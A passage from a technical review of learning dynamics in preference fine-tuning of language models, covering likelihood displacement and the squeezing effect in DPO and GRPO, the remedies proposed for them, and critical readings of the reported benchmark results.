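When the good output loses probability, other outputs gain it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this loss "likelihood displacement" and examined which outputs gain. They call it benign if those outputs are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, the prompt contains a statement, and the model answers in one token whether it agrees. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

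| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

The last row is harmless because the model still agrees and only spells its answer differently. In the first row, training the model to prefer "No" taught it to answer "Yes".

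The earlier arithmetic for a pair that differs in one token seems to contradict this because it assumed that each token's logit could change independently. In a language model, a token's logit is the inner product of the model's internal vector with a vector for that token, so changing the internal vector moves every logit at once. DPO pushes the internal vector along the difference between the two tokens' vectors.

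For example, let the first coordinate stand for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−2, 1). Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector by (1, −1). The logit of "No" changes by −1, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +1. If the model started with 85% on "No", 10% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never", it ends with 53%, 46% and 0.4%. The two negative answers share their disagreement, so subtracting one from the other leaves a direction that points towards agreement. (The example keeps the token vectors fixed. Training updates them too, which helps "No".)

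Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO behaves well on a single token, but their proof assumes that the internal vectors are frozen and only the last layer is trained. The two results are compatible, and developers usually train more than the last layer.

### Refusals that taught compliance

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers per prompt from each model and marked a refusal as preferred over an answer that complied. When both answers refused or both complied, they used a reward model to pick the preferred one. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

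After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusal was the only goal of training, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so the drop also doesn't reflect a difference in style between two sources, which DPO has picked up in other cases. Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers, and the refusal rate fell both times.

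To find such pairs in advance, they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the token positions of the preferred output, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Then:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

Replacing the internal vectors in this score with gradients gives the negative of the good output's change in the entanglement formula, so a high score predicts a fall in the good output's probability. Computing the score takes one pass over the data and no training.

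Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, another general preference dataset. They trained separately on groups of 512 pairs at five levels of CHES. The probability of the preferred outputs fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one output into the other, had been suspected earlier as a cause, but it predicted almost none of this variation. This is slightly at odds with the sentiment experiment, where shared words clearly caused the harm. A plausible explanation is that pairs in ordinary preference data rarely differ by a single word, so edit distance is a poor measure of how the model represents them.

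The raw score also depends on length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between internal vectors were positive, so a long rejected output scores high partly because it has more tokens. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues therefore normalised the score by length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it, and raised it more than DPO with an added SFT term did on the full data. Training on less data can't fully explain this increase. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again.

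### Later explanations, and falls that do no harm

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) later confirmed that the probabilities of both good and bad outputs can fall during training. In Pythia-410M trained on the Anthropic-HH preference data, probability shifted towards outputs the model already favoured, which is called the squeezing effect.

Researchers agree less on the cause. *BPO* (2025) attributes the fall to a difference in difficulty. Training can make a rejected output less likely by raising the probability of almost any other token, but making a particular output more likely requires raising the probability of specific tokens, which is harder to learn. This difference may well contribute, but it would also apply to dissimilar pairs, where Razin and colleagues saw the preferred outputs become more likely, so similarity has to be part of the explanation.

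More importantly, a fall in the likelihood of preferred outputs may not make a model's answers worse. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere's 7B and 35B Command R models with DPO and two related losses, and used a reward model to compare their answers with those of other chat models. A higher likelihood for preferred outputs, or a wider margin over rejected ones, didn't reliably give better answers. Models with a high likelihood for preferred outputs recalled facts better, while those with a slightly lower likelihood gave more varied answers and did better on new prompts. The comparisons used a single reward model, so "better" here means better by its scores.

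Shi and colleagues propose two signs that the preferred output's probability has fallen too far. One is a drop in entropy over the ten most likely next tokens. Suppose a preferred token has 80% and one alternative has 20%. As the preferred token falls to 50%, entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1, and the model has only become less certain. If the preferred token keeps falling to 20%, entropy drops back to 0.72 because the alternative now has 80%. The other sign is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the model more likely to sample an odd token, such as a word from another language.

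A fall in the preferred output's probability is harmless when the probability goes to outputs that are at least as good. It may even be desirable when the preferred output is only the better of two weak ones. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, the student could often write better answers than the ones it was trained to prefer, so there was no reason to make the preferred answers more likely. The case is different when the preferred output is a mathematical proof, a human demonstration or a refusal, because the developer wants the model to produce that kind of output.

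### Right answers that GRPO hardly reinforces

GRPO draws its right and wrong rollouts from the same model, so they are often very alike. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the right ones. They sampled eight rollouts for each mathematics problem and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they applied one GRPO update, starting from the original model each time, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answers.

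On many problems, training barely raised the likelihood of the right answers, and in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it lowered the likelihood of a large share of them. Deng and colleagues use the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for both a drop in likelihood and a negligible rise. When they removed the training updates that penalized wrong answers, the likelihood of the right ones often rose several times as much.

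In the worst-affected problems, the wrong rollouts were nearly right. Some had the correct answer in a format the grader rejected. Another problem was to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong rollout listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct list of primes as heavily as the mistake.

Dropping the penalties altogether doesn't solve the problem. When Deng and colleagues reinforced only right answers, the likelihood of those answers rose more than with ordinary GRPO, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% on five mathematics tests, against 41.1% with GRPO.

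Their remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty only on the tokens where it does the most damage. It compares each token in a wrong rollout with every token in the right rollouts. For each pair, it multiplies the similarity of the two internal vectors by the similarity of the two prediction errors, and the token's score is the sum of these products. *ResRL* finds the same two factors in the output head. To set a threshold, the method computes how strongly the tokens of each right rollout support the right rollouts on average, then takes the lowest average and adjusts it by a constant. Tokens in wrong rollouts that score above this threshold get a smaller penalty. In the example about primes, these include "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

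The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the five tests after training on MATH.

| Model | Before | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

NTHR scores higher every time, but the margins are small for tests of this size. The 3B model's entire gain comes from AMC, where its score rose by 12.5 points, while its average on the other four tests hardly changed. The one-update experiment is better evidence that the method works as intended, because removing the penalty from the selected tokens raised the likelihood of correct answers far more than removing it from the same number of random tokens.

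### The collapse of search agents

Lazy displacement makes training less efficient in single-turn mathematics, and it may make training fail with search agents. Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write search queries, read the results and answer a question. When trained with GRPO, its models often improve for a while and then collapse, with the reward dropping to zero.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, tracked the likelihood of correct rollouts through a training run that collapsed. The likelihood stayed flat at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120. The reward rose during both phases, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the decline. After step 120 the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and the model began to produce nonsense.

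Their analysis identifies two conditions that make the displacement worse. One is similarity between the internal vectors of right and wrong rollouts. A wrong rollout often starts with a good search and goes wrong later. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of the wrong rollouts retrieved the same documents as a right one. Two such queries may be worded differently, so the pushes on them don't cancel as they would for an identical opening. The likelihood of the first action fell faster than that of the second, as this explanation predicts.

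The other condition is that the wrong rollouts have a low likelihood, because an unlikely token gets nearly the full downward push. The model's next words become less likely as it reads more search results, which are text it didn't write. Displacement also lowers the likelihood of everything the model writes, which strengthens the next penalties and causes more displacement.

On-policy sampling fails to limit this here, even though it should help because the trainer rarely penalises a rare output. The failure is probably because the model writes many different unlikely wrong rollouts as it becomes less certain, and a large share of them begin with the same good search.

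Deng and colleagues add a penalty called LLDS to the GRPO loss to stop the spiral. If an update has made an action less likely in a rollout with an advantage of zero or more, LLDS penalises the tokens in that action whose probability fell. Without the penalty, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed at around step 200. A very weak penalty (λ = 0.01) delayed the collapse by about 20 steps, and λ = 0.2 prevented it.

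Average exact-match accuracy on seven question-answering tests rose from 33.6% with GRPO to 44.1% for that model, and from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7B base model. The GRPO figures come from the original Search-R1 work, which allowed four turns instead of three. They are from the best checkpoint before collapse, so much of the gain presumably comes from being able to continue training. The 3B base model needed a variant with a lighter penalty on the final answer, because it otherwise tended to search only once. The variant reached 44.0%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO and 36.0% for plain LLDS.

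This is good evidence that keeping up the likelihood of correct actions stabilises training, but weaker evidence that displacement is the root cause of the instability, because a penalty on falling probabilities would also slow other kinds of drift. Earlier researchers blamed a mismatch between the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains on them, and LLDS might help with that too.

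### What each remedy protects

The remedies differ in which probabilities they keep from falling. One of them, *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026), computes a separate weight for each token of the rejected output.

| Remedy | Used with | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Added SFT term | DPO | The whole preferred output, at every step |
| DPO-Positive | DPO | The whole preferred output, once it falls below its reference probability |
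| Filtering by CHES | DPO | Preferred outputs in general, by discarding the pairs that would lower them |
| NTHR | GRPO | Tokens in wrong rollouts that resemble those in right ones |
| GAW-PO | DPO | Tokens in rejected outputs whose gradients align with those of preferred outputs |

An SFT term adds −λ log π(y⁺) to the DPO loss. Shi and colleagues name Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models trained this way. The term adds more of g⁺ to the step. In the case with squared norms of 1 and 4, giving the term the same weight as the DPO push moves the good output's change from −0.5 to +0.5 and the bad output's from −2.5 to −1. At twice that weight, the bad output's change is +0.5, so it becomes more likely too.

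DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the extra push conditional. Inside the logistic function of the DPO loss it subtracts:

λ · max(0, log π_ref(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁺ | x))

This term is zero when the preferred output is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. When the output is less likely than that, the coefficient on g⁺ rises from β to β + λ. DPO-Positive was designed for pairs that differ by only a few edits. When Yuan and colleagues compared losses on a summarisation dataset with Mistral 7B, the log-probability of the preferred output fell under DPO and rose under DPO-Positive and the losses with an SFT term.

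Both methods bring back some imitation, so the model can again learn the flaws in the preferred outputs, as it does in SFT. In the four-answer example, DPO could train the model to prefer the jumbled answer C to the jumbled answer D without making it less tidy. Adding one SFT step on C raises the share of correct answers from 73% to 82% but cuts the share of tidy ones from 50% to 38%, because it teaches the model to copy the jumble that DPO's subtraction had cancelled. The SFT term is therefore safest when the preferred outputs are worth imitating in full.

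GAW-PO leaves the preferred output alone and weakens the penalty on parts of the rejected one. Before training, it computes the gradient of every rejected token, using a small adapter to keep the cost down. It takes the inner product of this gradient with that of the paired preferred output, and with the average over all preferred outputs, and keeps the larger value, s. The token's weight is:

w = σ(−s / max |s|)

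The maximum is over the tokens of the same rejected output. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, and an unrelated token gets 0.5. GAW-PO thus weakens every penalty by an amount that depends on the alignment. Even a uniform weight of 0.5 would fix the case above, giving +0.25 for the good output and −0.5 for the bad one. But Dutulescu and colleagues found that uniform or random weights with the same average did worse than alignment-based weights, so it also matters which tokens' penalties are weakened most.

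With the weights, the pushes on a shared opening also no longer cancel exactly. A token there gets +1 from the preferred output and −w from the rejected one, which leaves a net push upwards. This can help when the model gives a shared opening token too little probability. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that DPO can't directly repair such a token. However, a flawed opening gets pushed upwards too, as it does with an SFT term.

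Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7B OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks over three seeds. The model scored 39.9 after SFT, 41.0 with DPO and 42.0 with GAW-PO. GAW-PO's largest gains over DPO were 4.4 points on the reasoning test BBH and 3.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.8, below DPO (33.3) and the SFT model (31.5). Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run, though later runs on the same data can reuse them.

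Those scores are for β = 0.1. Lower values let the model move further from the reference model. DPO did best at about 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO scored 47.8 at 0.002, higher than DPO at any setting. This suggests that much of the damage from DPO at low β comes from penalising text that good outputs need.

Filtering by CHES is the only one of these remedies that leaves the loss unchanged, but it may remove the pairs that differ only in the error, from which the model can learn most precisely what to avoid. The remaining pairs differ more clearly, so they may also differ in length, layout or tone, and DPO then trains the model on those differences as well as the intended one. This hardly mattered in the refusal experiment, because a refusal and a compliant answer differ mainly in the way the developer cares about. For a long mathematical solution with one wrong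 step, weighting the tokens seems better, because it keeps the nearly correct solution in the training data and avoids penalizing its correct steps.

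## Bad outputs the model would hardly ever produce

A rejected output can also be so unlike anything the model writes that penalising it teaches almost nothing. Suppose a trainer could delete an output of probability p and rescale the other probabilities to add up to one. Each would be divided by 1 − p, so together they would gain p. Deleting an answer that the model gives 60% of the time would therefore free 60 percentage points of probability for other answers, while deleting one that it gives once in a thousand tries would free only 0.1 percentage points. If training on the rare answer moves more probability than that, the excess is a side effect.

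Every exact wording of a long output has a tiny probability, so for long outputs the bound is useful only when applied to a kind of mistake across all its wordings. For example, if a model ends a third of its answers to 17 × 6 with 112, removing that mistake in every wording would free a third of the probability. An implausible negative contains a mistake that the model rarely makes in any wording.

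Penalising one rude reply may also make other rude replies less likely, because the replies share features. In Hamdan and Yuret's experiments with Likra, even wrong answers from an unrelated test helped a little, though plausible ones helped more. But penalising one bad output can make another more likely, and the softmax function alone can cause this.

### The squeezing effect

Suppose the next token decides the model's answer, and the options are a wrong answer at 60%, the correct one at 30%, another answer at 9% and gibberish at 1%. A downward step of size 1 on one option raises the logit of each other option by that other option's probability. The table compares two such steps with deleting the gibberish.

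| Option | Before | Delete gibberish and rescale | Push gibberish down | Push the wrong answer down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 60% | 60.6% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| Correct answer | 30% | 30.3% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| Another answer | 9% | 9.1% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Gibberish | 1% | 0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Lowering the probability of the gibberish makes the model worse. The wrong answer gains 8.3 percentage points, less than one of which comes from the gibberish. The rest comes from the correct answer and the other alternative, because their logits rise less than the wrong answer's. If training instead lowers the probability of the wrong answer, the correct one rises to 44%.

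An option gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, weighted by probability. For a small step on option k, the one-step formula turns this into a condition on every other option j:

p_j > Σᵢ pᵢ² − p_k

Here the sum of squares is 0.458. Penalising the gibberish sets the threshold at 0.448, so only the wrong answer is above it and gains probability. Penalising the wrong answer makes the threshold negative, so every other option gains. The correct answer, at 30%, gains only if the penalised option has a probability above about 16%.

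Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They prove that when only the last layer changes, a downward step always lowers the probability of the penalised output and always raises that of the most likely other output. The effect on the remaining outputs depends on the starting probabilities. They tend to lose more when the distribution is already concentrated on one output, and when the penalised output was already unlikely. The condition above gives the same result, because concentration increases the sum of squares and a small p_k subtracts little from it. A larger step amplifies these changes, as does a longer internal vector, because the vector's squared length multiplies the step.

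An experiment with a small classifier that chose among 50 options illustrated the effect. When all the options started about equally likely, the probability taken from the penalised one spread evenly over the rest. In an uneven distribution, penalising the most likely option raised the probability of the other likely options. Penalising an option with a probability of roughly one in 100,000 raised the top option's probability a lot and lowered that of every other option, including several that had been fairly likely.

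*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the squeezing effect geometrically. Under a negative gradient, the gap between the model's probabilities and the training target grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The proposed remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation, counteracts this growth by computing each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher. The paper treats the squeezing effect and "likelihood displacement" as the same phenomenon. They overlap, but a preferred output can also lose probability because it resembles the rejected one, even when the rejected one is quite likely.

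On-policy sampling limits squeezing because a model that rarely writes gibberish is rarely penalised for it. If we multiply each push in the example by how often the model gives that answer, penalising the gibberish leaves the correct answer's probability at just under 30%, while penalising the wrong answer raises it to 38%. These figures only describe the average effect, and a rare bad rollout can still get a large penalty when it appears in a GRPO group.

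### DPO on answers from other writers

In off-policy DPO, people or other models wrote both answers, so the model being trained may assign both a low probability. Ren and Sutherland studied this with Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of both answers during training, along with that of text the model never trained on, such as ChatGPT's rephrasings of the two answers and unrelated English sentences.

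DPO widened the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, as intended, but almost every tracked response became less likely. Training directly pushed up only the preferred answer and directly pushed down only the rejected one, so the preferred answer's probability fell more slowly than those of its rephrasings, while the rejected answer's fell faster than those of its own rephrasings.

The missing probability had gone to the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland found the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer, given the preferred answer up to that point. The sum of these tokens' log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, whereas SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred answer itself only from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a sensible answer when put together, so the model became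 much more certain without necessarily becoming more accurate. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this certainty is why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

A longer SFT stage makes the model more certain and the rejected answers less likely, which should make squeezing worse. This prediction also held, as the tracked answers lost probability faster when SFT ran for more passes before DPO.

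The theory behind these experiments covers the downward push on the rejected answer but not the upward push on the preferred one. When the two answers differ at a token but share the same preceding text, part of the upward push cancels the side effects of the downward push. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this and argue that squeezing still dominates once the preceding text differs. That seems plausible for answers by different writers, which usually diverge within a few words.

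Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to GRPO. It treats many fine-tuning methods as SFT with different sources of examples and different effective learning rates, some of them negative. An implausible negative in off-policy DPO is the worst combination of the two, because the model would not have written the example and the learning rate on it is negative.

### Imitating the rejected answers first

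Ren and Sutherland propose a counterintuitive remedy, which is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so the later penalty has non-negligible probability to remove and shifts less to the model's most likely tokens.

They trained one model this way and another with SFT on preferred answers only, then gave both the same DPO training. ChatGPT and Claude compared the two models' answers. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model that had imitated both kinds of answer.

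| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model that imitated bad answers starts out slightly worse, as expected, but overtakes the other during DPO. The tracked answers also lose probability more slowly, which supports the explanation. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the judges disagree by 9 to 14 points after DPO begins.

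Whether it makes sense to fine-tune on rejected answers before DPO depends on what those answers are like. In ordinary preference data, many of them are reasonable replies that a rater liked a little less, and imitating them teaches the model useful features that they share with the preferred answers. But if the rejected outputs are gibberish or instructions for making a weapon, it would be strange to train the model to write them and then rely on DPO to undo that training.

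### Why DPO does not screen out easy pairs

DPO starts by giving every pair the same weight, whether the rejected answer is the model's most likely output or nonsense it would never produce. A pair's weight falls as its margin grows, but the margin measures change since the reference model, so it starts at zero for every pair.

In DPO, an easy pair loses most of its weight before the model learns much from it. Suppose a rejected answer starts with a log-probability of −300 and training lowers it to −350, while the preferred answer's log-probability stays the same. With β = 0.1, the pair's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.007 and it has almost no weight in further training. The model has become less likely to write an answer it would hardly ever have written, and it has learned nothing about choosing between two plausible answers.

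The four-option example shows what the pair costs in the meantime. These are the results of one step of size 1, assuming that the context is the same for both answers:

| Training step | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% |
| Imitate the correct answer | 59% | 32% |
| Prefer the correct answer to gibberish | 54% | 40% |
| Prefer the correct answer to the wrong one | 72% | 19% |

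Using gibberish as the rejected answer gives a worse result than using no rejected answer. Imitating the correct answer lowers the logit of the model's most common wrong answer by 0.60, but penalising the gibberish raises it by 0.60, so training on the pair leaves that logit unchanged.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, studied easy negatives in vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. They argue that the weight DPO gives to moderately easy pairs fades too slowly. It is still between 0.01 and 0.2 when the model already separates the two answers fairly well, at margins of about 14 to 46 with β = 0.1. Over this range, training keeps penalising answers the model has practically ruled out.

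Their method, cooling-weighted DPO, looks directly at how likely the rejected answer is now. It computes the average log-probability per token, ℓ, and a weight:

w = σ((ℓ − ℓ_floor) / τ)

L = −log σ(β · (Δ⁺ − w · Δ⁻))

Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the two answers' changes in log-probability since the reference model, and the developer chooses ℓ_floor and τ. With a floor of −3 and τ = 1, a rejected answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token gets a weight w of 0.88, and one with an average of −6 gets 0.05. When w is close to zero, training on the pair is close to imitation, because it does little except make the preferred answer more likely. This effect weakens as that answer's probability rises.

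They trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B and averaged the results over five runs. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and MMMU and MMBench test how well a model answers questions about images.

| Training | COCO captions (CIDEr) | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| SFT | 136.5 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| GRPO | 138.2 | 72.8 | 86.9 |
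| Cooling-weighted DPO | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |

The method consistently improves on plain DPO, but besides adding the cooling weight, it takes most of its negatives from the model itself and changes the SFT stage that comes first. Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time and report that most of the gain comes from the cooling weight. They describe the SFT stage as keeping negatives from becoming too unlikely, as Ren and Sutherland's remedy does, but the loss they print penalises the model when negatives become too likely.

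### Choosing rejected answers by reward

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can choose better rejected answers. A common recipe samples about five answers per prompt from the model, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. More samples should give a better best answer and a clearer contrast. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that they didn't help. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 instructions, was 45.2% with five samples per prompt and 46.9% with 20, but only 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. (These win rates include a correction for answer length.)

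To find the cause, they took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards for each prompt. They picked out the answers with the highest and lowest rewards and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven answers make 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained each of four models on every one. In a follow-up with 400 samples per prompt, they repeated 11 of the pairings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

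| Reward of the rejected answer | Preferred answer: highest reward | Preferred answer: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| μ − σ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| μ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| μ + σ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42 | – |

The best answer to use as the rejected one has a low reward, but not the lowest. Results vary little between μ − 2σ and μ, so avoiding the two extremes seems to matter more than choosing an exact reward. When the rejected answer's reward is too high, the two answers are about equally good and the model has trouble telling them apart. The training loss barely moved when the highest-reward answer was paired with one at μ + 2σ.

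Pairs whose rejected answer has the lowest reward resemble the easy pairs described above. Of the six datasets whose loss Xiao and colleagues compared, the one that paired the highest-reward answers with the lowest-reward ones produced the lowest loss, but its win rate was well below the best. They attribute this to saturation, arguing that the reward gap grows with the number of samples, so the logistic function flattens and the learning signal shrinks. This explanation can't be quite right for DPO, because the DPO loss doesn't use the reward model's scores. Every pair starts with the same weight, and its signal shrinks only after the model has learned to separate the two answers, which may happen very quickly when the rejected answer is extreme.

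Low reward is also different from low probability. Every answer in this experiment came from the model before DPO, so none was implausible in the way that an off-policy answer can be. But the worst of 400 answers shows something the model rarely does, whereas about one answer in 44 falls below μ − 2σ if the rewards follow a normal distribution. Training can take little probability away from a fault that appears once in 400 answers. The worst answer may also be an outlier that the reward model scored badly for some odd reason.

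The resulting recipe uses the best of all the samples as the preferred answer and the worst of only five as the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues treat the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer with a reward of μ − 2σ. For normally distributed rewards, it is on average only about 1.2σ below the mean, but the table suggests that the difference hardly matters. With 400 samples, the recipe reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual one. On most of the models, performance kept rising up to 200 samples, though more slowly towards the end.

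Some developers filter by type of error as well. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) starts from about 600,000 mathematical solutions and uses an automatic verifier to score how wrong and how absurd each one is. It discards solutions that are completely off track. From the rest, it builds about 10,000 pairs in which the rejected solution has a wrongness score between 0.3 and 0.7, on a scale of 0 to 1, and a noticeable flaw in structure or logic.

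### Wrong answers trained to look right

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* goes further and trains a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions. The method, Plausible Negative Samples (PNS), runs GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the usual reward turned round:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct format, wrong answer | 1 + 0.5 · r_rm + 0.5 · r_cot |
| Correct format, right answer | 0.5 · r_cot |
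| Bad format | −1 |

The score r_rm comes from a reward model, built on Qwen3-4B and trained to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. A wrong solution gets a high score when the reward model misclassifies it as correct. The score r_cot comes from a language model that judges whether the reasoning is relevant, supports the conclusion, follows the instructions and avoids repetition. Both scores range from 0 to 1. The format check requires real mathematical steps and a final answer in the right place. Without this check, the model being trained could get the reward by leaving out the answer.

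GRPO can make a right answer less likely even when its reward is positive, because it compares each output's reward with the group average. Suppose a convincing wrong solution gets a reward of 1.9, a clumsy wrong one 1.3 and a well-written right one 0.45. The average is about 1.2, so training lowers the probability of the right solution.

After 200 training steps, this model supplies the rejected solutions for DPO, and the target model's own correct solutions are the preferred ones. The paper tests three target models, each already trained with ordinary GRPO. It compares PNS with three other ways of using negatives after that training: SFT on wrong solutions, following Tian and colleagues; DPO with wrong solutions from rejection sampling, which draws solutions and keeps those with wrong answers; and DPO with wrong solutions from a generator trained on a language model's judgments of quality.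 The table gives the average scores as printed.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.28 | 29.01 | 19.70 |
| GRPO | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| GRPO, then SFT on wrong solutions | 37.86 | 31.89 | 23.42 |
| GRPO, then DPO with rejection sampling | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| GRPO, then DPO with the LLM-judge generator | 38.69 | 31.98 | 22.46 |
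| GRPO, then DPO with PNS | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

PNS is the only negative-sample method that beats the GRPO model on any of the three targets, and it does so on all three. But the gains are small, at 0.46, 0.55 and 0.24 points, and don't match the 2.03% average improvement claimed in the abstract. The printed averages are also the sum of seven scores divided by eight. Dividing by seven gives gains of 0.52, 0.63 and 0.28 points and leaves the ranking unchanged.

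The individual scores, before and after adding PNS to the GRPO model, are less consistent than the averages:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.40 → 77.80 | 69.20 → 69.40 | 49.40 → 51.40 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.00 → 14.67 | 6.00 → 6.67 | 6.33 → 7.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.33 → 9.67 | 2.67 → 4.00 | 0.33 → 2.00 |
| OlympiadBench | 42.67 → 40.89 | 32.44 → 31.85 | 16.89 → 17.19 |
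| AMC | 50.48 → 49.28 | 33.73 → 33.61 | 22.65 → 20.24 |
| ARC | 85.67 → 90.44 | 80.72 → 81.14 | 69.80 → 69.03 |
| GPQA | 39.90 → 36.36 | 32.32 → 34.85 | 30.81 → 31.31 |

For every model, both AIME scores rise and the AMC score falls. The largest AIME gain, 3.67 points, comes from 11 more correct attempts out of 300. The results have no error bars, so an average gain of half a point could easily be noise.

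The comparison with rejection sampling also depends heavily on one test, GPQA. Guessing should score 25% there because each question has four options, but rejection sampling scores 21.21 with both the 3B model and Llama, so those models may have had trouble giving a readable answer. Without GPQA, rejection sampling beats both GRPO and PNS on Llama but remains far behind on the 3B model.

PNS solutions are "plausible" in the sense that the reward model gives them scores close to those of correct solutions, while rejection-sampled ones mostly score below zero. This is partly by construction, because the generator was trained to score well with that same reward model. The scores also don't measure how likely the target models were to write such solutions. A single Qwen generator wrote the negatives for all three targets, so they were off-policy, and the paper doesn't report their probability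 under the targets. The results therefore bear on how convincing a wrong solution looks, and only indirectly on the squeezing effect.

Making the samples takes a lot of computation. Before DPO can begin, a developer has to train the reward model, run a second round of GRPO with language-model judges scoring the outputs, and sample the solutions. The reinforcement learning ran on servers with 32 H20 GPUs, and the reward model and DPO ran on 16 A800 GPUs. One generator can serve several target models, which reduces the computation per model. With gains this small, a fair test would compare the method with using the same computation for more GRPO or for filtering the target's own mistakes, but the paper includes neither comparison.

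### Near-misses that are right

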